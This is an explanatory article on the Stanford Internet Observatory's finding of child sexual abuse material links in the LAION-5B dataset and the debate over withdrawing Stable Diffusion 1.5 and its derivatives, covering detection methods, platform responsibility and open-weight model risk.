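# David Thiel's call to withdraw Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the risks of openly released image models

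## Stable Diffusion 1.5, LAION-5B and the first warnings (2022 to mid-2023)

In December 2023 David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023) that LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 and other AI image generators, contained links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). He called for every model based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safety measures to be deprecated (declared obsolete and no longer maintained) and, where feasible, no longer distributed. By then probably thousands of models were derived from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and many copies were on private computers that no company could access.

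Stable Diffusion 1.5, which the company Runway released in October 2022, generates images from text descriptions. Training such a model requires an enormous number of captioned images, and those used for the early versions of Stable Diffusion came from LAION-5B.

### Building LAION-5B

The German high-school teacher Christoph Schuhmann founded the nonprofit LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network) in 2021 to make datasets and models open to all. It published LAION-5B in 2022. Hugging Face and Stability AI funded the work, according to *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024), a case study by the child-safety nonprofit Thorn. Hugging Face runs a website where people share models and datasets, and Stability AI is a start-up that became closely associated with Stable Diffusion.

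The data for LAION-5B came from Common Crawl, a US nonprofit that has archived public websites since 2008. LAION's researchers extracted the link to each image in the archived pages, along with its alternative text, a short description for people who cannot see the picture. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) reports that this produced 5.86 billion pairs of image and text.

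Much alternative text makes a poor caption, so the researchers used a machine-learning model to compare the text with the image. The model turned each into a list of numbers and measured how similar the two lists were, and the researchers discarded pairs that were too different. In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023), Thiel gave Justin Hendrix the example of an ant that the text called a fruit. The test checked only whether the text matched the image, so an abusive image with an accurate caption would pass.

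LAION published a very large table. Each row holds a link to an image, the image's dimensions, its caption, an English translation of the caption, and a few machine estimates, including the probabilities that the image carries a watermark and that it is "not safe for work". The table contains no images, so anyone who wants to train a model on it runs a program that downloads them from the websites that host them. Because links die, two teams that do this a year apart end up with somewhat different collections. Thiel mentioned copyright as one reason for distributing links instead of images. Because no central body holds the images, an open dataset of this kind is also hard to clean or recall, as the Stanford Internet Observatory noted in *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

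The safety score only labelled images, so whoever trained a model had to decide what to do about explicit ones. LAION also tried to remove the worst material, using a classifier and its own list of keywords. Thiel thought that some of the keywords made sense and others did not. He told Hendrix that a child-safety organisation could have helped LAION filter out all *known* CSAM while it assembled the dataset. Such organisations work largely from lists of already identified images, so this filtering might have missed CSAM that nobody had yet identified.

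Stability AI's researchers trained the first models on a subset called LAION-Aesthetics, about 1.2 billion English-captioned images that another LAION model had rated as attractive enough. The rating did not measure safety. It was not neutral either, since Taylor and colleagues found that images with captions mentioning women were more likely than others to reach the top-rated tier. According to Thiel, the early models were trained on images that LAION's own score had marked as probably unsafe, and on pictures of children as well as pictures of adult sexual activity. He told the Associated Press, in PBS's *Study shows AI image generators are being trained on explicit photos*, that training on a scrape of the whole internet "should have been confined to a research operation".

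### What a model learns, and what releasing it means

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. In training, software adds random noise to a picture and gives the noisy version to a neural network along with the caption. The network estimates the added noise. After each attempt, the software adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to make the next estimate slightly better. After many rounds, the network can start from pure noise and remove it step by step, guided by a user's text, to produce a new picture.

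The finished weights are a file of numbers and do not include the training pictures, although diffusion models can memorise some individual images. Mostly the weights capture regularities, such as which visual features go with the words "horse" and "astronaut". A model can then combine the two without having been trained on a picture of an astronaut on a horse. Thorn points out that this capacity gives a general-purpose model two ways of becoming able to produce abuse imagery. Its training data may have contained enough CSAM for the model to reproduce it, or the model may combine what it learned from adult sexual content with what it learned from ordinary pictures of children. Keeping CSAM out of the training data prevents only the first.

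A company that has trained such a model can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send in requests. It can then refuse a prompt, check each picture before delivery, suspend an account, and fix a weakness for every user on the same day. If the company instead publishes the weights, as Runway did, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can download the file and run it at home. Stable Diffusion came with a filter for finished images, but anyone running the model on their own computer can turn the filter off. Thiel described this kind of release as "just handing out a raw model to the world".

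People can also change the models they download. Fine-tuning means continuing the training on new images, and it needs far less data and computing power than the original training because the model can already make pictures. The derivative model does some things much better than its parent. In *The Legal & Technical Challenges of Computer-Generated CSAM*, an early 2024 episode of the Stanford podcast Moderated Content, Thiel recalled that a significant change to a generative model used to cost at least thousands of dollars, perhaps tens of thousands. By then people could generate explicit images on a fairly ordinary home computer. In *LAION and the Challenges of Preventing AI-Generated CSAM*, Gupta (2024) described one-click tools that let anyone with a laptop download and fine-tune models.

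People fine-tune models mostly for purposes unrelated to abuse, such as getting a drawing style or a consistent character. But in Thiel's view the communities around Stable Diffusion 1.5 had put most of their effort into explicit content, and they shared the results through hosting platforms, websites that offer models for download. Gorwa and Veale (2023) argue that these platforms face one of the hardest moderation problems yet, because an AI model can both "contain" content and serve as an open-ended tool. A moderator can see what an uploaded photograph shows, but can tell very little from a file of weights about what somebody will make with it.

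### A disputed release

Several organizations contributed to Stable Diffusion 1.5. The underlying method came from the CompVis research group at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, and Runway's chief executive credited the model to Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of the university. Stability AI supplied the computing power. When Runway put version 1.5 on Hugging Face in October 2022, Stability AI asked the site to take it down.

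Stability AI and Runway disagreed about who controlled the model. In the thread *Legal issue(s)*, a Hugging Face employee posting as julien-c reported that Stability AI had described the upload as a leak of its intellectual property. Hugging Face flagged the page as disputed, said it knew nothing of any agreement between the two companies, and invited both to answer in public. Runway's chief executive replied that version 1.5 was a continuation of research that Runway and the Munich group had already published. He denied any breach and thanked Stability AI "for the compute donation to retrain the original model". Stability AI's lawyers then withdrew the request, and Hugging Face closed the thread.

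The complaint, as Hugging Face relayed it, concerned only ownership. Some commenters guessed that Stability AI had been holding the model back until it could restrict sexual content, but the company did not give that reason there. Another commenter quoted the earlier versions' licence, which gave every user a perpetual and irrevocable right, subject to its terms, to copy and redistribute the model and its derivatives. If that reading was right, Stability AI had little to gain from pursuing the complaint. Runway also could not later recall the copies it had given away.

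These roles were hard to separate, so when campaigners sought the removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in 2024, Thorn gave them an account of five organisations that had played a part in the model or its dataset: Runway, the Munich group, Stability AI, LAION and Hugging Face.

### Why users stayed with version 1.5

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, a month after version 1.5. Before training it, the company used LAION's safety score to remove images that were probably explicit. Thiel acknowledged that the score proved useful, but the first models had already been released.

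Many users disliked the more heavily filtered versions and kept using 1.5. A commenter in the Hugging Face thread had predicted that restrictions on later versions would lead fewer people to upgrade. The growing number of derivative models made for 1.5 probably also kept people on it. A company with a hosted service can retire an old version for everyone at once, but users of an open-weight model can keep the old version and will switch only if they think the new one is better. For someone who wants explicit images, a filtered model is worse. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, a legal paper on which Thiel assisted, notes that people continued to use versions of the early models after official releases with more controls. She adds that developers' terms of use often forbid pornographic or illegal uses, but that nobody can enforce them thoroughly.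 In early 2024, Thiel said on the Moderated Content podcast that 1.5 was still the most popular model, though a newer one was becoming more popular among people who make explicit content.

### Thiel and the June 2023 paper

Thiel came to this subject from computer security, where he worked for about ten years as a consultant and researcher. At iSEC Partners and later NCC Group, he managed the North American security consulting and research team. He then moved to Facebook, where he worked on security for Facebook and Instagram and increasingly on what he calls human safety, which covers sextortion, stalking and similar abuse. He joined the Stanford Internet Observatory around mid-2020 and built tools there for analysing social media. Stanford's page *David Thiel* now lists him as the observatory's former chief technologist.

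Thiel's work on generated imagery began to appear before anyone had measured the CSAM in LAION-5B. *Generative ML and CSAM* (Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, 2023), published jointly by the observatory and Thorn on 24 June 2023, traced realistic abuse imagery to the open-source community around image models. Hobbyists there had largely succeeded in generating convincing adult pornography, and other people then used the same models and techniques to produce CSAM. Consumer hardware had become powerful enough to do this, and the developers of the early models had released them with few controls to prevent further training on explicit material. There was also evidence that offenders had fine-tuned models on images of children whose abuse imagery was already circulating, producing new images of them.

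In a sample of online communities dedicated to child sexual abuse, Thorn found that photorealistic generated images still made up less than one percent of the CSAM files that members shared. That share had risen steadily since August 2022, when Stable Diffusion was first publicly released. About 66 percent of the generated images in the sample looked photorealistic.

Thiel and colleagues expected this to change fast. They wrote that content indistinguishable from real photographs was "likely to be common in the very near future", and the Stanford Internet Observatory's *New report finds generative machine learning exacerbates online sexual exploitation* added that the problem would probably worsen unless a broad range of organisations intervened. The forecast about realism held up well. When Thorn repeated the analysis for its 2024 case study, the photorealistic proportion of generated images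 had risen to 82.8 percent, but generated images still made up only around one percent of all CSAM in the sampled communities. Both figures come from Thorn's internal sampling and are a poor guide to the absolute number of images, which could grow considerably while the percentage stayed flat.

Even a modest volume of generated CSAM worried Thiel and colleagues because it could interfere with how investigators find children in danger. Platforms detect most CSAM with perceptual hashes, fingerprints of known images that still match after small changes, and most of what they find has circulated for years. An image that matches no known hash may therefore mean that somebody is abusing a child now, and the US clearing house for such reports, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, uses this to decide which reports to send to the police first. It received more than 32 million reports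 in 2022 and marked roughly 49,000 as urgent. Newly generated images don't match known hashes either, so if they became very common, investigators could lose time looking for children who do not exist while real victims waited. Thiel and colleagues warned that this could severely hinder investigations and prosecutions.

Their proposals included watermarks embedded in generated pictures, training that would bias models against sexual depictions of minors, and cooperation between industry and policymakers on safety measures. They conceded that determined people would eventually defeat the technical measures. A more basic problem was that developers could add watermarks to their next release, but people who already had the old model could keep using it indefinitely. Thorn later gathered AI companies around a set of child-safety principles, and ten companies, including Stability AI, committed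 to them at the launch in 2024.

In mid-2023, the training data was still largely unexamined. Thiel told Hendrix that people who worked with LAION-5B had mentioned disturbing images and captions to one another, but nobody had tried to count them. By law, they could not search for CSAM and had to report any they happened to find.

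## What Thiel found in LAION-5B (September to December 2023)

The study began with a tip from Alex Champandard, an AI researcher who had noticed an entry in LAION-5B whose Spanish caption seemed to describe child exploitation. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023), someone had already reported a suspicious entry to Hugging Face in August 2022. One of LAION-5B's engineers replied in March 2023 that the link was dead but LAION had removed it anyway because of the caption. After Champandard posted about the matter, Margaret Mitchell, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, replied that people had spent a lot of time looking for CSAM and had found none.

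Thiel took up the question in September 2023. He told Hendrix that he first ran the suspicious sample through PhotoDNA, Microsoft's service for recognising known abuse images, and got no matches. This settled little, because a caption is weak evidence of what a picture shows and PhotoDNA recognises only images that somebody has already identified. Thiel then had to work out how to check a dataset of this size without breaking the law.

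### A search that had to be targeted

The Stanford Internet Observatory already checked all the social media material it collected with PhotoDNA, a service that matches pictures by perceptual hash. By default, the service accepted about five queries a second. At that rate, checking all 5.85 billion entries in LAION-5B would have taken about 37 years. LAION's own classifier had flagged 3 percent of the images as unsafe (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, *LAION-5B*, 2022). Checking only those roughly 175 million images would still have taken more than a year.

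Thiel therefore started with the entries most likely to be CSAM, judging by their captions and LAION's safety scores. His software sent PhotoDNA only each image's link, and Microsoft's servers fetched the image and reported whether it matched. The Stanford researchers never received or viewed any of the images, because US law has almost no exception for research on such material.

Links that matched went to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a charity whose staff may lawfully look at the images. The staff removed false matches, recorded the type of abuse, and marked cases where they could not judge the person's age. Thiel needed this check partly because he then used the confirmed images to search for similar ones, and any false match left among them would have led to more.

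The similarity search used the lists of numbers that LAION had used to compare images with captions. Pictures of similar subjects have similar lists, so Thiel could find the entries closest to each confirmed image and send those to PhotoDNA too. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* gives figures for one segment of the LAION-5B images with non-English captions. The first pass produced 27 matches. Searching around them turned up 2,773 candidates, of which 1,954 were still online, and PhotoDNA matched 88 of those. That is about one in 22, a very high rate for a dataset whose images are nearly all harmless. The 88 matches included only 43 distinct images, some of which appeared as many as eight times.

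Thiel used a classifier from Thorn, which estimates how likely a picture is to be CSAM, to look for abuse images missing from PhotoDNA's lists, and passed the highest-scoring links to C3P. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house, also gave him access to a list of cryptographic hashes. A cryptographic hash identifies one exact file. If someone resizes the picture or alters a single pixel, the hash changes, so this method misses many copies that PhotoDNA would catch. But LAION's metadata already included such hashes, so Thiel could compare the two lists without fetching any pictures, which presumably let him identify some images whose links had died.

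### How much there was

The study reported 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, of which outside organisations had validated 1,008. An entry could count as suspected if it matched a list or scored highly with the classifier. The 2,218 unvalidated entries were not necessarily false alarms, because C3P could inspect a picture only if it was still online.

Press accounts of the findings varied. David (2023) reported at least 1,679 illegal images in *Researchers uncover child abuse imagery in popular AI training dataset*, and Gizmodo credited PhotoDNA with finding all 3,226, although Thiel had combined several methods. The observatory's announcement mentioned only "hundreds" of known images. Some of the variation may come from changes to the report, since the Stanford repository lists six modifications in the week after publication and another in April 2024.

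Out of 5.85 billion entries, 3,226 is about 0.55 per million, so someone opening entries at random would have to look at roughly 1.8 million to expect to find one. Mitchell's statement that people had looked and found nothing could therefore be accurate and still be weak evidence that the material was absent.

Thiel examined more than 32 million entries, or about half a percent of the dataset, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). He picked entries that were more likely than the rest to contain CSAM, so it would be a mistake to scale his count up to the whole of LAION-5B, which would give nearly 600,000 instances.

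The true number was probably higher than 3,226. The report called its count "a significant undercount" because the industry's hash lists are incomplete, LAION's safety classifier made mistakes, and Thiel had no access to the images as LAION had originally downloaded them. About 30 percent of the links he checked were dead. If the dead links had led to CSAM as often as the live ones, the total would be about 43 percent higher than the count from live links alone. Thiel put this correction at 30 to 50 percent, and he expected links to CSAM to go dead faster than others. Developers who downloaded the images in 2022 may have received some whose links were dead when Thiel checked them a year later.

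Thiel told Hendrix his "gut feeling" was that the real figure could be two to five times what he had found. He did not specify whether he was multiplying the validated instances, which would give roughly 2,000 to 5,000, or the suspected ones, which would give about 6,500 to 16,000. He also pointed to a large amount of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) in which nobody could tell whether the person was an adult. He considered that a separate problem, since most people who take nude pictures of themselves do not want them in a training set.

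LAION later disputed the higher estimates. While preparing a cleaned version of the dataset, LAION (2024) compared all of LAION-5B with more than 16 million hashes from C3P and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and with further hashes from Thiel. It found 2,236 matching links and called this an upper bound, because many of the links were probably dead. This is good evidence that the amount of *known* CSAM was in the low thousands. The total amount of CSAM could be higher, because the comparison used exact hashes and would miss altered copies and images that no organisation had catalogued. The figure is also lower than Thiel's 3,226, so either some of his suspected instances were not CSAM or LAION's method missed some of them.

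### From links to a model's behaviour

Thiel acknowledged in the report that a few thousand CSAM images among billions might not "drastically" change what a model could produce, since the model could already combine the concepts of children and sexual activity. He still judged that the material "likely" had some influence.

Repetition was one reason for concern, because a model trained on many copies of a picture is more likely to produce something close to it. For an abuse image, this could mean reproducing a real victim's likeness. The eight copies in the links justify investigating that risk, but they do not establish that any model memorised the picture.

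The count also covers all of LAION-5B, but the developers of Stable Diffusion trained on only parts of it. For example, the 27 matches and their neighbours came from the part with captions in other languages, while the early models relied mainly on English captions. Stability AI told The Register that it had trained its own models on a filtered subset, but declined to say whether it had known about the problematic content. The developers of the early models, however, had not excluded images with high unsafe scores, and Thiel told Hendrix that most of the CSAM he found had such scores, so some of it probably went into training. It is not known how many of these images were used or what the models learned from them.

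To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare models trained with and without the material, which would be very hard to do lawfully. *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, a later CISPA paper by a team led by Ana-Maria Cretu, found that removing pictures of children from training data gives only limited protection. That study also concerned ordinary pictures of children, so it does not show how much the CSAM in LAION-5B mattered.

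### Where the filtering failed

Much of the material came from mainstream social media, blogging platforms and adult sites, many of which scan for known CSAM. Thiel told Hendrix that he had not thought much about how it could remain online there. Platforms usually check pictures at upload, so a picture uploaded before the platform began scanning, or before its hash was added to the lists of known CSAM, stays online unless the platform scans old uploads. Common Crawl then archived the pages. Rich Skrenta, who heads Common Crawl, held LAION responsible for screening the material it used, according to O'Brien and Hadero (2023) in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*.

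In response to the study, LAION pointed to the filtering measures in Schuhmann (2021). *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* describes an earlier and smaller collection. A model compared each image with a list of category words to estimate whether it was sexual. The software then discarded images that seemed both sexual and connected with children, based on the caption and further estimates about the picture. Schuhmann considered this very cautious because it discarded many harmless images. But when LAION's team checked 3,456 samples by hand, the tagging had caught four explicit images and missed eight. Twelve images are too few for a reliable error rate, and LAION built a specialised classifier for LAION-5B. Schuhmann and colleagues still warned that harmful images were likely to get through. They had left most offensive content in so that researchers could study it, and they recommended the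 dataset only for academic research.

Thiel thought these methods were poorly suited to the task. Some of LAION's keywords were legal terms about age. A general-purpose image model cannot reliably recognize such concepts in a picture, and people who post abuse images are unlikely to use the terms in captions. "The mechanisms they used were just not super impressive," he told 404 Media. *A widely used AI image training database contained explicit pictures of children* (Jones, 2023) reports that he thought the builders were enthusiasts with little experience of safety work.

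Like Thiel, Lloyd Richardson, C3P's director of information technology, thought that LAION could have filtered out the known CSAM. He added in Forbes' *Stable Diffusion 1.5 Was Trained On Illegal Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2023) that a dataset containing known CSAM would certainly also contain unknown CSAM. *From Pixels to Prose* (2024), a paper on another dataset, showed that checking images against hash lists was practical at a smaller scale. It reported that running samples from a different web collection through PhotoDNA produced 92 matches, which were removed. LAION came to agree, and in 2024 it advised anyone building a dataset from the web to obtain hash lists from expert organisations.

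LAION had known that its filters might fail. In a public chat in 2021, its lead engineer, Richard Vencu, wrote that the team had tried to eliminate illegal images but that "there's no guarantee all of them are out". Bryce Westlake, who researches CSAM, suggested to 404 Media that dataset builders have a reason not to look too closely, because the public will accept only zero abuse images, no method can guarantee zero, and anyone who finds some has to act.

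### The takedown and the copies left behind

On 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report, LAION took LAION-5B and the earlier LAION-400M offline. LAION (2023) called this a temporary step "in an abundance of caution" and invited the Stanford researchers to help improve its filters. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, it added that European data protection law required the CSAM data to be deleted immediately. LAION expected to bring the datasets back in the second half of January 2024 but did not release the cleaned version until August.

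Thiel had not contacted LAION beforehand. LAION complained that it heard of the findings from Bloomberg one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. Security researchers normally warn the organisation responsible first so that it can fix a flaw before others exploit it, and LAION argued that Thiel should have done the same. LAION has a point, because earlier notice could have stopped new downloads sooner, though it would not have recalled existing copies. Stanford did report the links to NCMEC and C3P, which could seek the removal of the images themselves.

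People who already had the dataset were in an uncertain legal position. LAION had distributed only links, and 404 Media found it unclear how US law would treat a list of links to CSAM. Anyone who had used the links to download the images was in a more serious position. The report concluded that having such a collection, even one downloaded in late 2023, "implies the possession of thousands of illegal images". Thiel told Hendrix that the relevant laws were generally written for deliberate conduct or for large platforms with safety systems, not for a research group with perhaps a thousand illegal files among almost six billion. He thought nobody was quite sure what the law required, especially across borders. The report advised people who had built training sets from LAION-5B to delete them or have intermediaries clean them.

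### Why a list of removals would be dangerous

At first, Thiel had hoped simply to find the links to CSAM and have them removed. But hosting platforms keep a full history of changes to datasets like LAION-5B. If LAION had deleted a few thousand links and published the new version, the history would have shown exactly which ones it had deleted. Erasing the history would not have helped much, since anyone with an old copy could compare it with the new one. Some of the images would still have been online, and people could have used the deleted links to find them.

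LAION eventually removed tens of millions of other entries along with the illegal ones, so that comparing the old and new versions of the dataset would not reveal which were illegal. Taking down the images at their source also makes an exposed list less dangerous, but does nothing about copies people have already downloaded.

By December 2023 Thiel had largely given up on small corrections. He told 404 Media that the LAION datasets "kind of just need to be scratched" and that websites should stop offering them, though he accepted that researchers might keep copies and clean them. When he spoke to Hendrix on 29 December, the datasets had become harder to obtain. He thought most of the harm came from the models trained on them, but he knew of no platform that had removed one.

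## Thiel's case for withdrawing the model (from December 2023)

In the wording Hendrix read back to him in their interview, Thiel recommended ending distribution, "where feasible", of only those versions and derivatives of Stable Diffusion 1.5 "that have not had safety measures applied to them". The recommendation therefore does not cover derivatives with real safeguards or copies on private computers.

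Forbes kept the condition about safety measures, but some other press accounts made it less clear. O'Brien and Hadero's Associated Press story described the aim as making the model "disappear from all but the darkest corners of the internet". A weaker form of the condition appeared only in the next sentence, which said Thiel thought platforms could stop offering versions for download, particularly ones that had no safeguards and that people often used to make abusive images.

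It isn't clear what would count as a safety measure. The filter that came with Stable Diffusion hardly qualifies, since users can turn it off. On Moderated Content in early 2024, Thiel mentioned a more promising option, concept erasure, in which a developer retrains an existing model to remove a concept, such as that of a child. The technique was new, and he said nobody yet knew whether people could reverse it.

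Thiel also wanted researchers to keep studying Stable Diffusion 1.5, including how its developers made it and how the abusive material affected its training. He told Hendrix that they needed to find ways to do this as safely as possible. This would require keeping some copies of the model, though he did not say who should hold them.

### From the training images to the harm

Thiel argued that Stable Diffusion 1.5 could produce sexual images of children because it could combine concepts from its training data, which included sexual images of adults, ordinary pictures of children and probably some CSAM. Hobbyists then fine-tuned it, mainly to make better pornography, and this also made it more useful to people who wanted CSAM. Nobody can enforce a filter or a usage policy on a copy that runs on someone's home computer. A trained model doesn't need its dataset, so taking LAION-5B offline did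 not affect the models already in use. Thiel thought that limiting access to the datasets made some sense but that "the majority of the harm is really in the models", and the platforms offering those models could still act.

The claim that the model can produce CSAM is well supported. Thorn calls Stable Diffusion 1.5 "definitively capable" of it. Alex Stamos, a co-host of Moderated Content, said that some people who shared models for adult pornography warned users that they might create CSAM by accident. If so, even models not built for abuse could produce it.

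Stability AI's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, had accepted much of this reasoning a year earlier. When users complained about the filtering in Stable Diffusion 2.0, he replied that no critic could explain why it would make sense to publish a model containing both sexual content and images of children, according to The Decoder. He also pointed out that people could still adapt the new model to sexual content. The filtering therefore changed what the model did by default, but Stability AI did not expect it to stop everyone who downloaded the model from generating sexual content.

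As evidence of harm, Thiel told Hendrix about at least five incidents in the previous couple of months in which people had used what appeared to be models derived from Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of schoolchildren, some of them their own classmates. He said on Moderated Content that the effects of computer-generated images on the person shown can be as bad as those of a real photograph, and are sometimes worse. Thiel was judging by appearances and did not say which version people had used, so the incidents are better evidence against the Stable Diffusion family than against version 1.5 in particular.

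Thiel also complained that the model was so biased towards sexualising women that users sometimes could not get a picture of a clothed woman when they asked for one. He judged the models based on 1.5 "a pretty clear net negative" and said that people had to move on from "a toxic base-level model". A net judgement has to count benefits as well, and Thiel did not try to estimate them in his comments to Hendrix. Many people used these models for purposes unrelated to abuse.

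### What the CSAM in the training data contributed

People can easily confuse two claims about the CSAM in LAION-5B. One is that training on the images harms the children in them again, and the other is that the images gave the model its ability to produce more CSAM.

The claim about victims holds regardless of what the model can do. Dan Sexton, chief technology officer of the Internet Watch Foundation, told 404 Media that no victim would have expected a machine to learn from images of their abuse, and that keeping such images out of datasets matters a great deal to victims. Lloyd Richardson of C3P thought victims would be "absolutely disgusted" but probably not surprised, since they had lived for years with their images circulating.

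The small share of CSAM in the dataset is a poor reply to this argument. Muffett put the share at 0.0001 percent in *Suffice it to say that everyone in possession of a copy*, which is if anything slightly high, but the billions of other images do nothing for a child who appears in one of the abuse images. Thiel told 404 Media that LAION-5B was not comparable to a copy of the internet that happens to include some illegal material, because developers were "operationalizing" the images by training models on them.

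Muffett's percentage matters much more to the claim about the model's ability, which Thiel made cautiously. In the abstract of his study, he described it as an attempt to measure how far CSAM "may have played a role in the training process". His methods could establish that the images were in the dataset, but not what a model had learned from them. In a passage that 404 Media quoted, he therefore claimed only that they had likely influenced the model.

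Others were less cautious. O'Brien and Hadero reported as fact that the images had made it easier for AI systems to produce realistic explicit imagery of children. The Stanford Internet Observatory announced that the models were "trained directly on CSAM". This is a claim about their training data, but a reader could easily take it as an explanation of their output.

The distinction affects what to do about the model. If the model's ability to produce CSAM comes mostly from combining concepts, a version of 1.5 retrained without the CSAM would be nearly as dangerous, and the case for withdrawing 1.5 would be almost as strong even if Thiel had found nothing in LAION-5B. Thiel and colleagues had already described the misuse of these models six months before he reported the CSAM. If the objection is that training on the images exploits victims, safeguards on the model's output do not answer it,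 because the developers would still have used the images. Thiel's exemption for models with safety measures makes sense only if the main worry is what the model can produce.

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, found that current methods of filtering children out of training data do not protect open-weight models from being used to generate abuse material. Thiel's condition therefore looks demanding, since it is doubtful that any measure taken before release will hold once people can retrain the model. A cleaner successor would not be safe just because its developers had been more careful. Version 1.5 could still be worse, because it was released with the ability to generate such material and people had already made many derivative models from it.

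### Stability AI's reply and the copies nobody can recall

Ben Brooks, Stability AI's head of public policy, responded in Forbes that Runway, not Stability AI, had released version 1.5. A Stability AI spokesperson told 404 Media that the company hosted only versions with filters. The company had also trained its own models further to reduce remaining problems, and its hosted service checked both users' requests and the finished images.

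This is a reasonable defence against blame for the release, though Stability AI had supplied the computing power for the model. But the recommendation concerned a model already in circulation, and filters on Stability AI's servers have no effect on a copy of 1.5 that someone downloaded from Runway's page. Stability AI was also in a weak position to get the model removed from that page, because it had asked Hugging Face to take it down in October 2022 and then dropped the request.

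Richardson, whose organisation had verified many of Thiel's matches, told O'Brien and Hadero, "We can't take that back," because many people already had the model on their own machines. If he was right, no platform could undo the release, though he was not defending the model.

Thiel concedes this with the words "where feasible". He said that "legitimate platforms" could stop offering the model, and he criticised Civitai, a hosting platform popular with people who make AI pornography, for lacking safeguards against images of children. Removal would mostly affect people who did not yet have the model. Some would look for it elsewhere, and some would presumably give up or use another one. How much abuse this would prevent depends on the size of those groups, which is very hard to know. But removal would take the platforms little effort, and it would end their part in supplying the model.

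A platform that removes a model also has to recognise it when someone uploads it again. Rebecca Portnoff, Thorn's director of data science, suggested that companies could fingerprint misused models as they already fingerprint abuse images. "It's not currently happening," she told O'Brien and Hadero. Fingerprinting would work best for a short list of known files. Somebody would have to examine thousands of derivatives of 1.5 before a platform could know which ones to list.

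404 Media pointed to a legal precedent for deleting models, a remedy called algorithm disgorgement. The US Federal Trade Commission had used it in five cases against companies that had built models on improperly obtained data, including a settlement with Amazon over children's voice recordings. The remedy suits a company that has not released its model. A similar order against Runway could have made it delete its own copies, but other people would still have had theirs.

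### Does the model add to the risk?

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that critics of open-weight models often ignored whether people could easily cause the same harm without them. They wanted researchers to estimate the *marginal risk*, meaning the risk that open models add to what closed models and older technology already make possible. The paper appeared two months after Thiel's study, and its authors included employees of Hugging Face, GitHub and Meta, which host or release open models.

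They proposed six questions for any claim that open models are dangerous:

1. What exactly is the threat, and who would carry it out?
2. How much of this harm would exist without open models?
3. What defences against it already exist?
4. What evidence is there that open models add to the harm?
5. How easily could people defend against the addition?
6. What is uncertain, and what does the analysis assume?

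Kapoor and colleagues then graded seven studies, each on a different kind of misuse, such as phishing or biological weapons. They marked only one as complete on all six questions, the June 2023 paper on generated CSAM by Thiel, Melissa Stroebel and Portnoff. That paper gave a baseline for how common generated images were and covered existing laws and hash lists. It also gave evidence that most generated CSAM came from Stable Diffusion models, whose open weights made watermarking and monitoring difficult. It described problems that older tools had not caused on the same scale, such as the extra work for moderators and police, and the chance that someone caught with real CSAM would claim a computer had made it.

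The objection from marginal risk is therefore a much less serious problem for Thiel's case than for much of the writing about open models. The grade means that Thiel and colleagues addressed every question, but it does not mean that Kapoor and colleagues measured the risk themselves. It also applies to the June paper, which came before the recommendation to withdraw 1.5.

Kapoor and colleagues were closer to disagreeing with Thiel on remedies. They examined digitally altered NCII and concluded that open models add considerable risk. People had long made such images with photo-editing software and face-swapping programs, but open models made this much easier for non-experts, and closed services could at least enforce some limits. But because many image models run on a phone or a laptop, they thought that preventing the models' spread was "generally not feasible". They thought a crackdown on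 models tailored to producing NCII, however, was "feasible and warranted".

Applied to CSAM, this advice partly overlaps with Thiel's. His recommendation covers derivatives as well as the original, so under both, platforms would remove a derivative tailored to abuse. They differ on the general-purpose model it was built from. Kapoor and colleagues are surely right that nobody can stop such a widespread file from circulating, but that doesn't mean a reputable website should keep supplying it, and Thiel asked for little more than that websites stop.

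A better objection to removing the base model is that users might switch to another one. A platform in 2024 should therefore compare hosting 1.5 with a world where people use other open models instead. Thiel himself said that Stable Diffusion XL, a newer model, was becoming more popular among people who made explicit content. If offenders could switch easily, removing 1.5 would achieve less than its popularity suggests.

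Withdrawing 1.5 everywhere would also hinder research. Kapoor and colleagues observe that scientists need lasting access to particular models to repeat each other's experiments, and they criticise companies with closed models for retiring them so often. Their framework does not settle how much weight to give this problem because, as they acknowledge, it assesses risks but offers no way to compare them with benefits.

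### Thorn's case in 2024

Thorn took up the argument in its 2024 case study, which called Stable Diffusion 1.5 a "uniquely high risk". Thorn based this partly on the mix of images in the training data and partly on evidence of how the model was used. Derivatives of 1.5 that hobbyists had trained further on adult pornography were still the most popular means of producing CSAM in dark-web communities dedicated to child abuse. Some offenders also fine-tuned models on CSAM itself.

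The evidence about use matters most because it shows what offenders actually do and does not depend on knowing how the CSAM in the training data affected the model. However, popularity among offenders is an imperfect measure of a model's danger. Offenders may prefer 1.5 because it is unusually capable, or because hobbyists have spent years adapting it. If the hobbyists' work is the reason, the advantage could eventually pass to another model.

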